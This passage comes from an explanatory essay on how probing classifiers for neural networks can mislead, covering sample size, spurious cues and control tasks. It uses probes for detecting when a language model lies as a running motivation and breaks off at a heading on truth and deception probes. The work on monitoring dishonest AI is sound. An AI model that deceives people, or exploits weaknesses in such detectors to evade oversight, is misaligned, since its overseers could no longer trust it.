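and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level. Suppose one probe gets 80 of 100 items right and another gets 74, with x = 10 and y = 4. Then χ² is 36/14, or about 2.6, which is not significant. With 1,000 items in the same proportions it is about 26. The overlap matters as much as the gap. If the second probe had been right only where the first was, x would be 6 and y would be 0, and χ² would be 6 even with 100 items.

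Power is the probability that a test comes out significant when a difference of a given size exists. In the first version of this example, power is a little over a third with 100 items, so the researcher would usually miss a real gap of six points. She would need about 300 items to reach a power of 0.8, the conventional minimum, which Zhu and colleagues also adopted. They estimated power by simulation, repeatedly drawing part of the test data and counting how often the difference was significant.

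Their networks included the language model BERT and GloVe, a fixed set of word vectors. The table shows the range of results from pilots of different sizes for four of the comparisons.

| Comparison | Gap in the pilots (points) | Recommended training examples | Training examples at which power was sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and a damaged copy, detecting swapped words | 8.8 to 14.9 | 17,331 to 49,647 | 1,024 |
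| BERT and GloVe, tense | 0.9 to 4.9 | 158,315 to 4,600,037 | 16,384 |
| Linear probe and small neural network, sentence length | 2.5 to 4.9 | 40,001 to 148,437 | 12,288 |
| Linear probe and small neural network, detecting swapped words | 0.7 to 2.2 | 801,472 to 7,757,460 | more than 65,536, if any |

Zhu and colleagues regard the last comparison as having no detectable difference, which makes its recommendations meaningless. In the other three, every recommended sample size was large enough, but also several times larger than necessary. The recommendations also varied with the pilot, by a factor of 29 for BERT and GloVe, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to probes that had not been trained to their best performance.

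### A mistake in the count of classifiers

The bound depends on F, the number of classifiers the probe could turn out to be, which Zhu and colleagues miscalculate in their preprint. A probe on D dimensions has D + 1 weights, counting the threshold, and each is a 32-bit number with 2^32 possible values. Zhu and colleagues multiply these figures to get F = 2^32 × (D + 1). But the weights vary independently, so F should be (2^32)^(D + 1), or 2^(32(D + 1)), just as a lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 combinations, not 30. *Learning In Practice* (2019), a paper on how computers round numbers in machine learning, gives the general rule: d-dimensional linear models with b bits per weight occupy a space of 2^(bd) points.

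With the correction, the bound for D = 4,096, n = 65,536 and the same δ rises from 0.039 to about 1.7. An accuracy can't be wrong by more than 1, so this bound provides no information. Lowering it to 0.05 would take about 73 million training examples, compared with 40,000 without the correction.

One could object that the corrected count is too pessimistic, since many settings of the weights classify every example in the same way. Cover's theorem avoids this problem because it counts the different labellings that a linear probe can produce on n points. Lecture slides from ISTA, the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, give a bound based on that kind of count. It allows the true error rate to exceed the training error rate by up to

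√(2 ln C / n) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where C is the largest number of labellings that the classifier can produce on n points. When C is 2^n, the first term alone is about 1.18, and the slides call the bound vacuous. For 65,536 examples in 4,096 dimensions, the whole bound comes to about 0.7. That is still useless for a task with two equally common classes, where guessing has an error rate of 0.5.

Bounds of this kind cover the worst case over all distributions of data, including the arbitrary labels of Cover's theorem, so probes may not need tens of millions of examples. But because the bounds fail here, the figure of 40,000 has no theoretical support, and nobody should cite it as a requirement.

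The power tests are still valid, because they use only the measured answers of the two probes. They show that about a thousand training examples and 256 test examples were enough to detect a gap of around 13 points, while detecting gaps of a few points required test sets of several thousand. The recommendations in the table are also still somewhat useful as a rule of thumb. The formula depends only on the logarithm of the number of classifiers, so for linear probes on BERT the preprint's method amounts to dividing 384 by the square of the gap, written as a fraction. The constant has no justification, but dividing by the square is justified because halving the gap roughly quadruples the data needed to detect it.

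### Independent draws from which population?

The generalisation bounds assume that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, as the ISTA slides state. The simple confidence interval and McNemar's test also assume independent test items. A correction for templates allows items within a template to be related, but the templates must still be independent draws from the kinds of sentence that the conclusion is about.

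A convenience sample rarely meets this condition. Researchers don't draw templates at random from all the ways of stating a fact, or role-play prompts from all the situations in which a model might lie. A researcher who samples at random from a file of 100,000 role-played conversations can calculate a valid confidence interval for accuracy on that file. At an accuracy of 80 per cent, a sample of 10,000 conversations would give a margin of error of less than one percentage point, but the interval would still apply only to role-played conversations like those in the file.

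## How can a probe score well without reading the property?

A probe can do well on role-played conversations by recognising a dramatic story, even if its output is unrelated to whether the model is lying. A larger sample or a held-out test set won't reveal this problem, because the problem comes from how the researcher found the examples.

### How collecting data creates a cue

Suppose a language model gives 1,000 answers in dramatic stories and 1,000 answers to ordinary requests, and 100 of each are dishonest (the figures are invented). The setting is then useless for predicting dishonesty, since the rate is 10 per cent in both. A researcher wants 100 dishonest and 100 honest answers. She looks for lies mainly in the stories and for honest answers mainly among the ordinary requests, and collects the following:

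| Setting | Dishonest answers collected | Honest answers collected |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 90 of 100 | 10 of 900 |
| Ordinary requests | 10 of 100 | 90 of 900 |

In her dataset, 90 per cent of the story answers are dishonest, compared with 10 per cent of the others. Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. Write y for the label, c for the cue and S for the event that an example enters the dataset. Then

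P(y | c, S) = P(y | c) × P(S | y, c) / P(S | c).

The rule is easier to use with odds. For a given setting, the odds of dishonesty in the dataset are the odds in the population multiplied by P(S | dishonest, c) / P(S | honest, c). Among the stories, the population odds are 1 to 9. The researcher took 90 per cent of the dishonest answers and about 1.1 per cent of the honest ones, a ratio of 81, so the odds become 9 to 1. Among the ordinary requests, she took 10 per cent of both, so the odds stay at 1 to 9.

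The cue appears because she collected lies at a higher rate, relative to honest answers, in one setting than in the other. If she had used the same two rates for stories and ordinary requests, collecting lies at the higher rate would have made dishonesty more common in the dataset, but equally so in both settings, and would not have created the cue.

Suppose she sets aside half of her 200 examples at random as a test set. A classifier that only recognises stories will get about 90 per cent of them right. On all 2,000 answers, it would flag 900 honest answers as dishonest and miss 100 of the 200 dishonest ones. Collecting more test examples in the same way would only narrow the margin of error around 90 per cent.

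### A worked example with two features

Suppose an activation contains two useful numbers. The first, p, carries the property and averages +1 in positive examples and −1 in negative ones. The second, c, carries a cue and averages +3 and −3 respectively. Within each class, both numbers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and they are independent. The classes are equally common, and in the sample the cue always agrees with the label.

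The class means differ by (2, 6). Because the two numbers vary equally and independently within each class, this is also the direction of the best linear probe. Scaled by 1/2, the probe computes p + 3c and predicts "positive" if the result is above zero.

For a positive example, p + 3c averages 1 + 9 = 10, with a standard deviation of √(1² + 3²) = √10, or about 3.16. Let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The probe's accuracy is

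Φ(10 / √10) = Φ(3.16) = 99.92 per cent,

and the calculation for negative examples is the mirror image.

In a second network that does not represent the property, p would be pure noise. The best probe would use c alone, with an accuracy of Φ(3) = 99.87 per cent. The best probes for the two networks differ by about six errors in 10,000 examples, and a researcher would need about 50,000 test examples from each network to detect the difference reliably.

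Next, apply the first probe to data in which the cue is independent of the label. In half of the positive examples c still averages +3, so p + 3c averages 10 as before. In the other half c averages −3, and p + 3c averages 1 − 9 = −8. The accuracy is

½ [Φ(10 / √10) + Φ(−8 / √10)] = ½ (0.9992 + 0.0057) = 50.2 per cent.

A probe that used p alone would reach Φ(1) = 84.1 per cent on the same data. The table also gives results for a cue that always points the wrong way.

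| Probe | Cue agrees with label | Cue independent of label | Cue always disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| p + 3c | 99.92% | 50.2% | 0.6% |
| c alone | 99.87% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| p alone | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

A score of 99.9 per cent is therefore no evidence that the network represents the property, since a probe on a network without it would score nearly the same. The drop to 50.2 per cent shows that this probe depends on the cue, but not that the property is absent, and in this case the activations did contain it. To find out whether the property is there, the researcher has to fit a new probe to data in which the cue does not predict the label.

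### A probe can use a cue it does not need

In this example the cue raised the probe's accuracy by almost 16 points, so the best probe uses it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a common kind of probe can use a cue even when the property alone is enough for a perfect score.

They make the conditions as favourable to the probe as they can. The network is frozen, and its activations split neatly into features that carry the property and features that carry something else, here the cue. The property features alone separate the two classes perfectly. The probe is a maximum-margin classifier, which chooses the boundary that lies as far as possible from the closest training examples. (Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights tends towards the same boundary on separable data, if training goes on long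 enough.)

A probe is clean if it uses only the property features. Kumar and his colleagues prove that the maximum-margin probe gives the cue features nonzero weight if the cue separates the classes among the examples closest to the boundary of the widest-margin clean probe. The cue need not predict the label for any other examples.

The proof tilts the clean probe slightly and shows that its margin grows. Let w be the clean probe's weights, scaled so that the closest examples score exactly +1 or −1, and let e be a vector of length 1 along which the cue separates those examples. With p and c now standing for the whole sets of property and cue features, the tilted probe computes

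α (w·p) + ‖w‖ √(1 − α²) (e·c),

where ‖w‖ is the length of w and α is slightly below 1. The new weights are as long as the old ones, so a higher score on the correct side means a greater distance from the boundary.

For the closest examples, the first term shrinks from 1 to α, while the second adds a positive amount proportional to √(1 − α²). At α = 0.99, the first term has fallen by only 0.01, while the square root is 0.14. When α is close enough to 1, the second term adds more than the first loses, however weak the cue is. The other examples started farther away, so a small enough tilt keeps them all more than 1 from the boundary. The tilted probe therefore has a wider margin than the clean one.

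A few examples can tilt the probe toward the cue. Suppose the closest examples are a positive one with p = 1 and c = 0.5 and a negative one with p = −1 and c = −0.5. All the others lie at (p, c) = (3, −1) if positive and (−3, 1) if negative, so their cue has the wrong sign. The clean probe has a margin of 1, but the direction (2, 1) gives the widest possible margin, 1.12. The two closest examples therefore tilt the probe by 27 degrees, and adding a thousand more examples at the other two points would not change this.

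The appendix to *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* adds a converse that if a single number encodes the property, the maximum-margin probe uses the cue only if the cue separates the closest examples.

The assumption about the closest examples is easy to meet when data are scarce. With a few hundred examples and thousands of dimensions, a linear boundary can fit almost any labels, so even features that have nothing to do with the label will usually separate the closest examples by chance. The result therefore applies widely, but it guarantees only that the cue's weight is not zero. That weight could be too small to matter in practice.

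### Removing the wrong thing

A probe that mixes the property with a cue can also mislead researchers who use amnesic probing. They delete the probe's direction and take a drop in the network's performance as a sign that it used the property, but the drop may come from losing the cue.

In the two-feature example, suppose the network needs c for its own task and answers from the sign of c alone. It is right 99.87 per cent of the time. To test whether the network uses p, a researcher fits the probe p + 3c and projects this direction out. The second number in the activation changes from c to 0.1c − 0.3p, which averages 0 in both positive examples (0.3 − 0.3) and negative examples (−0.3 + 0.3). The network's accuracy falls to 50 per cent, and the researcher wrongly concludes that it used p.

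The projection also makes the network's answer depend on p. If p averages −1 and c averages +3, the second number now averages 0.6 instead of 0. Kumar and colleagues prove that this kind of mixing can happen in the first step of iterative null-space projection, a method that repeatedly fits a probe and deletes its direction. They also prove that enough repetitions can erase everything in the activation.

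They tested the method on three real datasets, using the language model RoBERTa, and on one synthetic dataset. In MultiNLI, a real dataset of sentence pairs, the task was to decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first. The property to remove was the presence of negation words such as "never", which are more common in contradictions. The other two real datasets consisted of tweets, and the property was the author's gender or race. In the synthetic dataset, the task was to detect number words and the property was sentence length.

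For each dataset, Kumar and colleagues first trained a classifier on examples that all had the same value of the property, so the classifier could not learn to rely on that property. Removing the property should then have made no difference to the classifier. They ran the removal on versions of the data in which the task label and the property label agreed in 50 to 99 per cent of examples.

On the synthetic data, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance at every level of agreement between the two labels, and fell faster when agreement was higher. On MultiNLI, it fell to chance at every level except 50 per cent, where the labels are unrelated. On the tweets, it ended below 60 per cent whenever the labels were correlated. In each case, a researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on the property.

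Stopping the removal early did not solve the problem. With 80 per cent agreement in the synthetic data, accuracy began to drop at the seventh removal step. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal began.

Adversarial training, another way to remove a property, adjusts the network so that it does its own task well while a probe for the property does badly. On MultiNLI this reduced the classifier's reliance on negation words but left a substantial amount, and on the other datasets it did not significantly reduce reliance on the property. The probe's score did not reliably show whether training had removed the property. Even after complete removal, the probe could still have used the task features to predict the property label as often as the task and property labels agree, and it could have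 scored the same with the property still present.

To measure reliance on a cue, Kumar and colleagues propose a spuriousness score. It uses only the examples in which the cue and the label disagree:

spuriousness = |1 − (accuracy of the classifier) / (accuracy of a clean classifier)|.

In the two-feature example, the probe p + 3c gets 0.6 per cent of these examples right and the clean probe gets 84.1 per cent, so the spuriousness of p + 3c is 0.99. Calculating this score requires labels for the cue and some examples in which the cue and the label disagree. The researcher could not calculate it from her own sample, because it has no such examples.

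Kumar and colleagues tested only two families of removal methods, and their claim that other probe-based methods would fail similarly is a conjecture. Still, their experiments show that a drop in performance after removal does not prove that the network used the property.

### Training a horse probe without horses

The most direct attempt to measure how much image probes rely on cues comes from Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*. They used the image classifier ResNet50 and photographs from Broden, and chose 148 kinds of object, such as horses, cars and buildings. For each object, they did the following:

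1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 photographs that contain the object and 50 that don't.
2. Apply it to other photographs without the object, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as containing it.
3. Train a second probe to tell these false positives from ordinary photographs without the object.
4. Test both probes on 100 new photographs with the object and 100 without.

No second probe was trained on photographs containing its object, yet these probes reached an average accuracy of 74 per cent, against 81 per cent for the ordinary ones. The two directions for an object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary probes for sinks and toilets, which often appear together.

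Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that a probe can reach high accuracy while "relying entirely on spurious correlations", and that much of the ordinary probes' accuracy comes from the same correlations. In some cases, the false positives support this. False positives for buildings suggested that the sky influenced the probes' predictions, and false positives for cars suggested that roads and buildings did.

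However, the design makes the two probes similar whether or not a cue is present. The first probe selects photographs that score high along its direction, so a second probe trained to recognise them will tend to find the same direction. With only the feature p from the earlier example and no cue, about 16 per cent of negative examples have a value above zero by chance, and these average 0.53. A second probe with its threshold halfway between 0.53 and −1, the average of all negatives, would have an accuracy of 83.5 per cent, against 84.1 for the first. The two probes would have a cosine similarity of 1, even though both read only the property.

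A false positive for "horse" may therefore be an empty pasture, or a cow that partly activates whatever the network uses to recognise horses. The experiment does show that a probe can predict an object fairly well without any examples of it. The figures of 74 per cent and 0.62 can't show how much of the ordinary probe's accuracy comes from the surroundings.

A second test by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues is better evidence on that point. They cut the object out of each test photograph and placed it on a random background that did not contain the object. The ordinary probes' accuracy averaged 82.9 per cent over five repetitions on the unaltered photographs, but fell to 55.1 per cent on the altered ones. Some of the drop could be because the altered pictures look odd. But the accuracy of another kind of probe, trained to match the object's outline, fell only from 63.3 to 59.0 per cent on the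 same pictures, which suggests that the ordinary probes relied heavily on backgrounds.

Training on more photographs helped the ordinary probes because a few of the additional examples broke the link between object and background. It helped probes based on the difference of means very little, since a few exceptions hardly move an average. The same happens in the two-feature example. If the cue doesn't match the label in 5 per cent of a large sample, the difference of means still gives the cue 2.7 times the weight of the property. Linear discriminant analysis, which accounts for variation within each class, gives them about equal weight. More data from the same source can reduce a probe's reliance on a cue if the source contains exceptions, but the score on that source doesn't measure how much reliance remains.

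### Changing the photographs

Ramaswamy and colleagues trained probes for the same object on two different parts of Broden, Pascal and ADE20k, and found that the probes pointed in very different directions. A possible reason is that photographs labelled "bedroom" in Pascal tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible, while those in ADE20k show whole bedrooms. A probe trained on one collection can use surroundings missing from the other.

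The choice of collection also changed the explanations of the network's output. These explanations used the labelled objects in each photograph to predict which scene the network would name, and listed the objects that mattered most. For an ice hockey arena, the list from ADE20k began with grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard, while the list from Pascal was plaything and road. The network was the same both times, so the differences came from the photographs and their labels.

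Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether some units' labels changed because a unit can respond to several things and each collection reveals a different one. Of the 69 units with changed labels counted in their appendix, only seven responded strongly to both labels. The main text counts 60 such units instead of 69.

They also found that objects are often harder to detect than the scenes they are supposed to explain. They measured average precision, which is how well a classifier ranks positive examples above negative ones, and adjusted it for how common each label is. The scores were 43.3 per cent for bathrooms, 39.9 for toilets and 18.8 for showers. If a network makes "bathroom" easier to read than "shower", a shower probe can gain accuracy by detecting bathrooms. This may also be why the sink and toilet probes in the later experiment were so similar.

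Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing photographs that resemble the network's training data. This makes an explanation more relevant to the network's usual inputs, but it does not separate an object from its surroundings. If horses stand on grass in both the chosen photographs and the training data, a horse probe can still use the grass.

### Is a pasture a spurious cue for a horse?

Horses live on pastures, so the link between the two isn't specific to one dataset. Someone who sees a blurred brown shape on grass is right to think a horse more likely than a piano. So it isn't obvious that a probe should ignore the grass.

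Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues call a feature spurious if it predicts the object but is not causally necessary for it. This definition covers the grass, but it is too broad. It also covers a horse's mane, since a horse with a shaved neck is still a horse. The definition is also too narrow. The false positives for "dog" suggested that the probe responded to features of living animals. Every living dog has such features, so they are not spurious under this definition, but a probe that detected only these features would confuse dogs with cats.

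Whether the grass is a confound depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. If she wants to find horses in more photographs from the same source, the grass is legitimate evidence, and a probe that ignored it would do worse. If she wants to find horses on beaches, or to claim that the network distinguishes horses from their surroundings, the grass is a confound. It is also a confound if she plans to delete the direction and test whether the network can still recognise horses, because the deletion would remove some of the network's information about grass.

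A network trained on photographs of horses in fields may not separate the two either. It could develop a single direction that responds to both, and a probe that found this direction would describe the network accurately. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues accept that a direction may be unable to match a human concept perfectly when the network doesn't represent the concept linearly. In that case, a researcher with better data would see that the network's category differs from their own, but could not find a direction for horses alone.

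## What did dataset artefacts do to conclusions about grammar?

Researchers got misleading scores when probing language models for grammar years before anyone probed for deception. Early probes for parts of speech and sentence structure scored very well. But probes on untrained networks scored nearly as well, so it was unclear what researchers could infer about training from the high scores.

### High scores from untrained networks

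In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) studied LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary. They trained some on tasks such as predicting the next word or translating, and left others with random weights. They then fitted probes to predict each word's part of speech, using Wall Street Journal articles from the Penn Treebank, a corpus annotated with 45 part-of-speech tags.

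Probes reached 97.0 per cent accuracy on the best trained network and 93.8 per cent on the best untrained one. A lookup table that gave each word its most common tag in the training data reached 89.9 per cent.

An untrained network can do this because it gives each word an arbitrary but fixed vector, so a probe can learn that the vector for "dog" goes with the tag "noun". The random layers also mix in traces of the neighbouring words in a fixed way. With enough examples, a probe can therefore learn that "run" is a noun after "the" and a verb after "they", even though the network has no representation of nouns or verbs.

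Memorising so many combinations takes a lot of data. When Zhang and Bowman kept only 1 per cent of the probe's training sentences, its accuracy on the first layer of the untrained network fell to 74.5 per cent, below the 81.8 per cent from a lookup table built from the same sentences. With the best trained network, the probe still reached 94.8 per cent.

Probes fitted to identify a neighbouring word from an activation did better on the untrained networks than on any of the trained ones. The trained networks' advantage in tagging therefore can't come from keeping more information about which words are nearby.

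The amount of probe data could reverse the ranking of a trained and an untrained network. One network had been trained to reproduce its input sentence. With all the data, probes on its first layer reached 91.8 per cent, less than on the untrained network, as if training had destroyed grammatical information. With 1 per cent of the data, they reached 80.1 per cent, more than on the untrained network.

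### A random label for every word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how easily a probe can memorise words. For parts of speech, it works as follows:

1. Draw a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary, with common tags more likely than rare ones.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence. "Dog" might become an adverb everywhere.
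3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations with these labels.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels:

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels.

Grammar is no help with the random labels. The probe has to recognise each word and reproduce the label it had in training. (Shuffling the labels of individual examples is a different test, because the same word then gets different labels in different places and there is nothing to memorise about it.)

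Hewitt and Liang used activations from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The table shows their results in per cent, with selectivity in percentage points.

| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

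The larger probes beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real labels and by more than 20 on the random ones, so almost all their extra capacity was useful only for memorising. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units removed much of that capacity with almost no loss of accuracy on the real labels. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a probe during training, was the most common way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably raise selectivity.

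Selectivity also separated the trained network from an untrained one more clearly than accuracy did. A linear probe reached 96.6 per cent accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 per cent on an untrained version, which on its own would suggest that training added almost nothing, but selectivity was 31.4 points on the second layer and 20.6 on the untrained version. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the second layer relied less on word identity and more on something the network had learned. This is plausible but indirect, because control accuracy measures how well a probe can memorise words when it has to, not how much the probe for the real labels did so.

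### What the control catches and misses

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network represents the difference between nouns and verbs. Her dataset has 1,000 nouns and 1,000 verbs, all equally common, and every word occurs in both the training and the test sentences. All the verbs happen to be in the past tense and end in "-ed", and none of the nouns end that way. One probe could memorise each word, while another could detect only the ending.

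| What the probe uses | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word's identity | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| The ending "-ed" | 100% | about 51% | about 49 |

The control task exposes the first probe. The second probe still looks excellent because the random labels are unrelated to word endings, even though it would call "bed" a verb and "sang" a noun. This kind of control task can't detect a cue that many different words of one class share.

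Researchers have to design a control for each cue they want to detect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will recover a correct answer when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all activations at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat the second control by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, so they were using more than position.

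Control tasks have also drawn objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task. The best way to solve the control task is therefore to memorise each word's label, whereas the real task also requires context. Subtracting one accuracy from the other compares two rather different problems.

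A probe can also reach high control accuracy without being powerful. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that uses prompts instead of a separate classifier reached 74.48 per cent accuracy on random tags. It was the least selective method tested, which would suggest a powerful probe, but the paper's other comparisons suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that the activations themselves may contain the identity of the word, which is what the control task requires.

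Newer models also keep information about each token's identity. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to recover each token from its activation. The probes were very accurate in the earliest layers, least accurate around the middle of the network, and somewhat more accurate again in later layers.

### How repeated words can hide a difference

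In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) examined 17 datasets covering ten edge-probing tasks and found that many test items also appeared in the training data. In edge probing, a probe receives the activations for one or two stretches of a sentence and predicts a label, such as a part of speech or whether "he" refers to "Barack Obama". By their count, a probe could label 97.1 per cent of the Penn Treebank part-of-speech items from memory, and 86.9 per cent of the items in a dataset of names, but only 3.4 per cent in a dataset of relations between nouns.

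They describe these as items that occur in the training data with only one label. This can't be quite right for the Penn Treebank. If 97 per cent of the test words had a single, correct label in training, a lookup table would be at least 97 per cent accurate, but Zhang and Bowman's was only 89.9 per cent accurate. Their table had a restricted vocabulary, which may explain part of the difference. The count makes more sense if it includes every test word that had the same label somewhere in training, even if the word also had other labels there.

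Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed the memorisable items from the test sets and retested the same probes. They used BERT, RoBERTa and copies of both with random weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent for BERT, using a probe with one hidden layer. The figures for the full test sets are calculated from the reported relative drops.

| Task | Full test set, trained | Full test set, untrained | Filtered, trained | Filtered, untrained |
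|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech (Penn Treebank) | 97.1 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 48.8 |
| Names of people, places and so on (CoNLL-2003) | 96.9 | 85.0 | 86.6 | 57.3 |
| Dividing sentences into phrases | 94.7 | 74.2 | 84.9 | 50.2 |
| Whether two words are grammatically linked (Penn Treebank) | 90.1 | 82.2 | 86.7 | 80.1 |

In 11 of the 17 datasets, filtering lowered accuracy more for the untrained networks than for the trained ones. The gap between them grew from 14 to 35 points for parts of speech but narrowed slightly for grammatical links between words, even though about two thirds of the Penn Treebank test items were memorisable.

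Dataset artefacts can hide a real difference as well as create a false one. Suppose two probes get every repeated item right but differ by 35 points on the remaining 3 per cent of items. Their overall scores differ by only about one point, so a researcher might conclude that the network had learned nothing about grammar from training.

The experiment is less decisive about how far this explains the original puzzle. BERT was already 14 points ahead of its untrained copy on the full test set, so repetition had not hidden the difference there. The filter also puts probes of an untrained network at a severe disadvantage, because the network gives a new word a vector largely unrelated to those of other words. A trained network tends to give similar words similar vectors, so a probe can guess that a new word is a noun without using the rest of the sentence. The wider gap shows that training helps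 probes with new words, but not how much of the help comes from representing sentence structure.

### Measuring how hard a label is to learn

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had addressed the same problem by changing the score instead of the data. They imagine that Alice has activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible.

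If both have a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label costs −log₂ p bits. This is 1 bit when p is 0.5, and about 0.15 bits when p is 0.9. For n labels the total is

L = −∑ log₂ p(yᵢ | aᵢ), summed over i from 1 to n,

where aᵢ is an activation and yᵢ its label. But Bob does not start with a trained probe, so the cost of obtaining one must also count.

One method, called online coding, does this by training the probe as the labels arrive. Alice sends the first 0.1 per cent of the labels without a probe. She and Bob each train the same probe on these labels, and she uses it to send the next batch in fewer bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels. The number of bits per label falls quickly if the probe can learn the labels from a few examples, and more slowly if it has to memorise them word by word. Zhang and Bowman's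 test with 1 per cent of the data measures one point on this learning curve, while online coding adds up the bits along all of it.

For ELMo's first layer, Voita and Titov's probe reached 97.5 per cent accuracy on real tags and 91.9 per cent on random ones. The online code lengths were much further apart, at 96 and 515 kilobits. On the layer below, which has no information about context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 per cent against 93.7), so its selectivity was negative. The real tags still had the shorter code, at 173 kilobits against 302. A second method, which directly counts the information in the probe's weights as part of the code length, gave similar results.

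Ray Choudhury and Kalra question whether researchers need description length when a dataset is large, since ordinary probes can separate trained from untrained networks once memorisable items are removed. They add that with many examples, the number of bits needed to describe a simple probe depends on its number of weights and the size of the dataset, and so is the same for any network. But the number of bits needed to send the labels still depends on the activations, so the total can differ between networks. They say they do not intend their paper as a general criticism of the method.

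Their explanation is compatible with Voita and Titov's. Memorised words inflate accuracy when they recur in the test set, and filtering addresses this. A probe also has to learn these words one at a time, which lengthens the code, and description length measures that increase.

But a short code does not rule out a spurious cue, because any cue that is easy to learn shortens the code. In the example with 1,000 nouns and 1,000 verbs, memorising an arbitrary label for every word would take about 2,000 bits, while the rule about "-ed" would take very few.

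### Nonsense words

Meaning is another cue to grammar. In a sentence about a dog, a bone and chewing, a probe could guess which words belong together from what dogs usually do. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tried to remove this cue. They trained two kinds of probe on ordinary sentences and tested them on grammatical but meaningless ones, like those in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky".

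Hall Maudslay and Cotterell trained two syntactic probes on ordinary sentences, then tested them on sentences that were grammatical but meaningless. Both probes did worse on the meaningless sentences, whether the activations came from BERT, GPT-2 or RoBERTa. For one probe, the share of grammatical links between words that it recovered fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points. They conclude that such probes do not properly isolate syntax, because the training sentences contain cues from meaning.

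The drop may also have occurred because the language model represents the structure of these sentences less clearly, since invented words are unfamiliar to it as well as to the probe. In that case, even a probe that used only syntax would do worse. The result is good evidence that scores on ordinary text overstate what the probes can do without meaning, but the 15.4-point drop does not measure how much the probes relied on meaning.

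### Probes for grammar in 2026

*Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) used a control task with a newer kind of input, the output of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, in the hope that each number stands for something interpretable. The study applied one to LLaMA-3-8B and fitted linear probes for 17 parts of speech to the autoencoder's output.

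Probe accuracy was 88 per cent with the real tags and 54 per cent when each word had a random tag. The paper concludes that word identity "plays a minor role", but another of its results suggests a larger role. A probe on the model's input embeddings, which represent each token without context, also reached 88 per cent. A probe on the original activations at layer 30 reached 92 per cent, so context added about four points.

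The two results are consistent because a trained model's embeddings already group words that behave alike. A probe can use what most nouns have in common without memorising each one. Random labels can't reveal this, just as they couldn't reveal the "-ed" rule. The 34-point gap shows that the probe did more than memorise arbitrary labels, but not that it used the sentence around each word.

Li and Kim tested their grammaticality probes against a wider range of cues, using 40 sets of minimal pairs from BLiMP, each built around one kind of error. For each of 25 language models, they fitted a probe to each set and tested it on all 40, giving 1,600 combinations. A probe that had learned a quirk of one template should fail on most of the other sets. For probes applied at the end of the sentence, the share of successful combinations ranged from 8 per cent for the smallest model to 94 per cent for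 Llama-3.1-8B. Leaving out combinations that tested the same grammatical phenomenon lowered the success rate by only about two percentage points on average.

Li and Kim also fitted probes just before the word that makes one sentence of a pair ungrammatical. The two sentences do not yet differ in grammaticality at that point, and the probes detected no signal beyond noise.

Probes were more accurate on sets whose sentences resembled the training sentences in length, vocabulary or activations. When Li and Kim used a regression to remove the estimated effect of these similarities, average accuracy was still well above that of probes trained on shuffled labels. The similarities they measured therefore do not explain the whole result, but the regression cannot correct for similarities they did not measure.

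A more direct test of sentence probability used probes fitted to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that detected probability should then have failed or given reversed answers. Instead, the largest average drop in accuracy for any model was 3.2 points.

This is much stronger evidence than a high score on one dataset, though the signal is often weak. To count as successful, a probe had to beat probes trained on shuffled labels by only five points. In the five strongest models, the successful probes averaged 66.6 per cent on English, where guessing would give 50.

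Li and Kim also tested probes on sentences that violate the usual restrictions on what a verb can combine with, so even the grammatical ones are implausible. Average accuracy was only about one point lower than on plausible sentences, which suggests the probes did not depend much on plausible meanings. But these sentences still use real words, and Li and Kim leave testing with invented words to future work.

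## Do truth and deception probes detect truth and deception?

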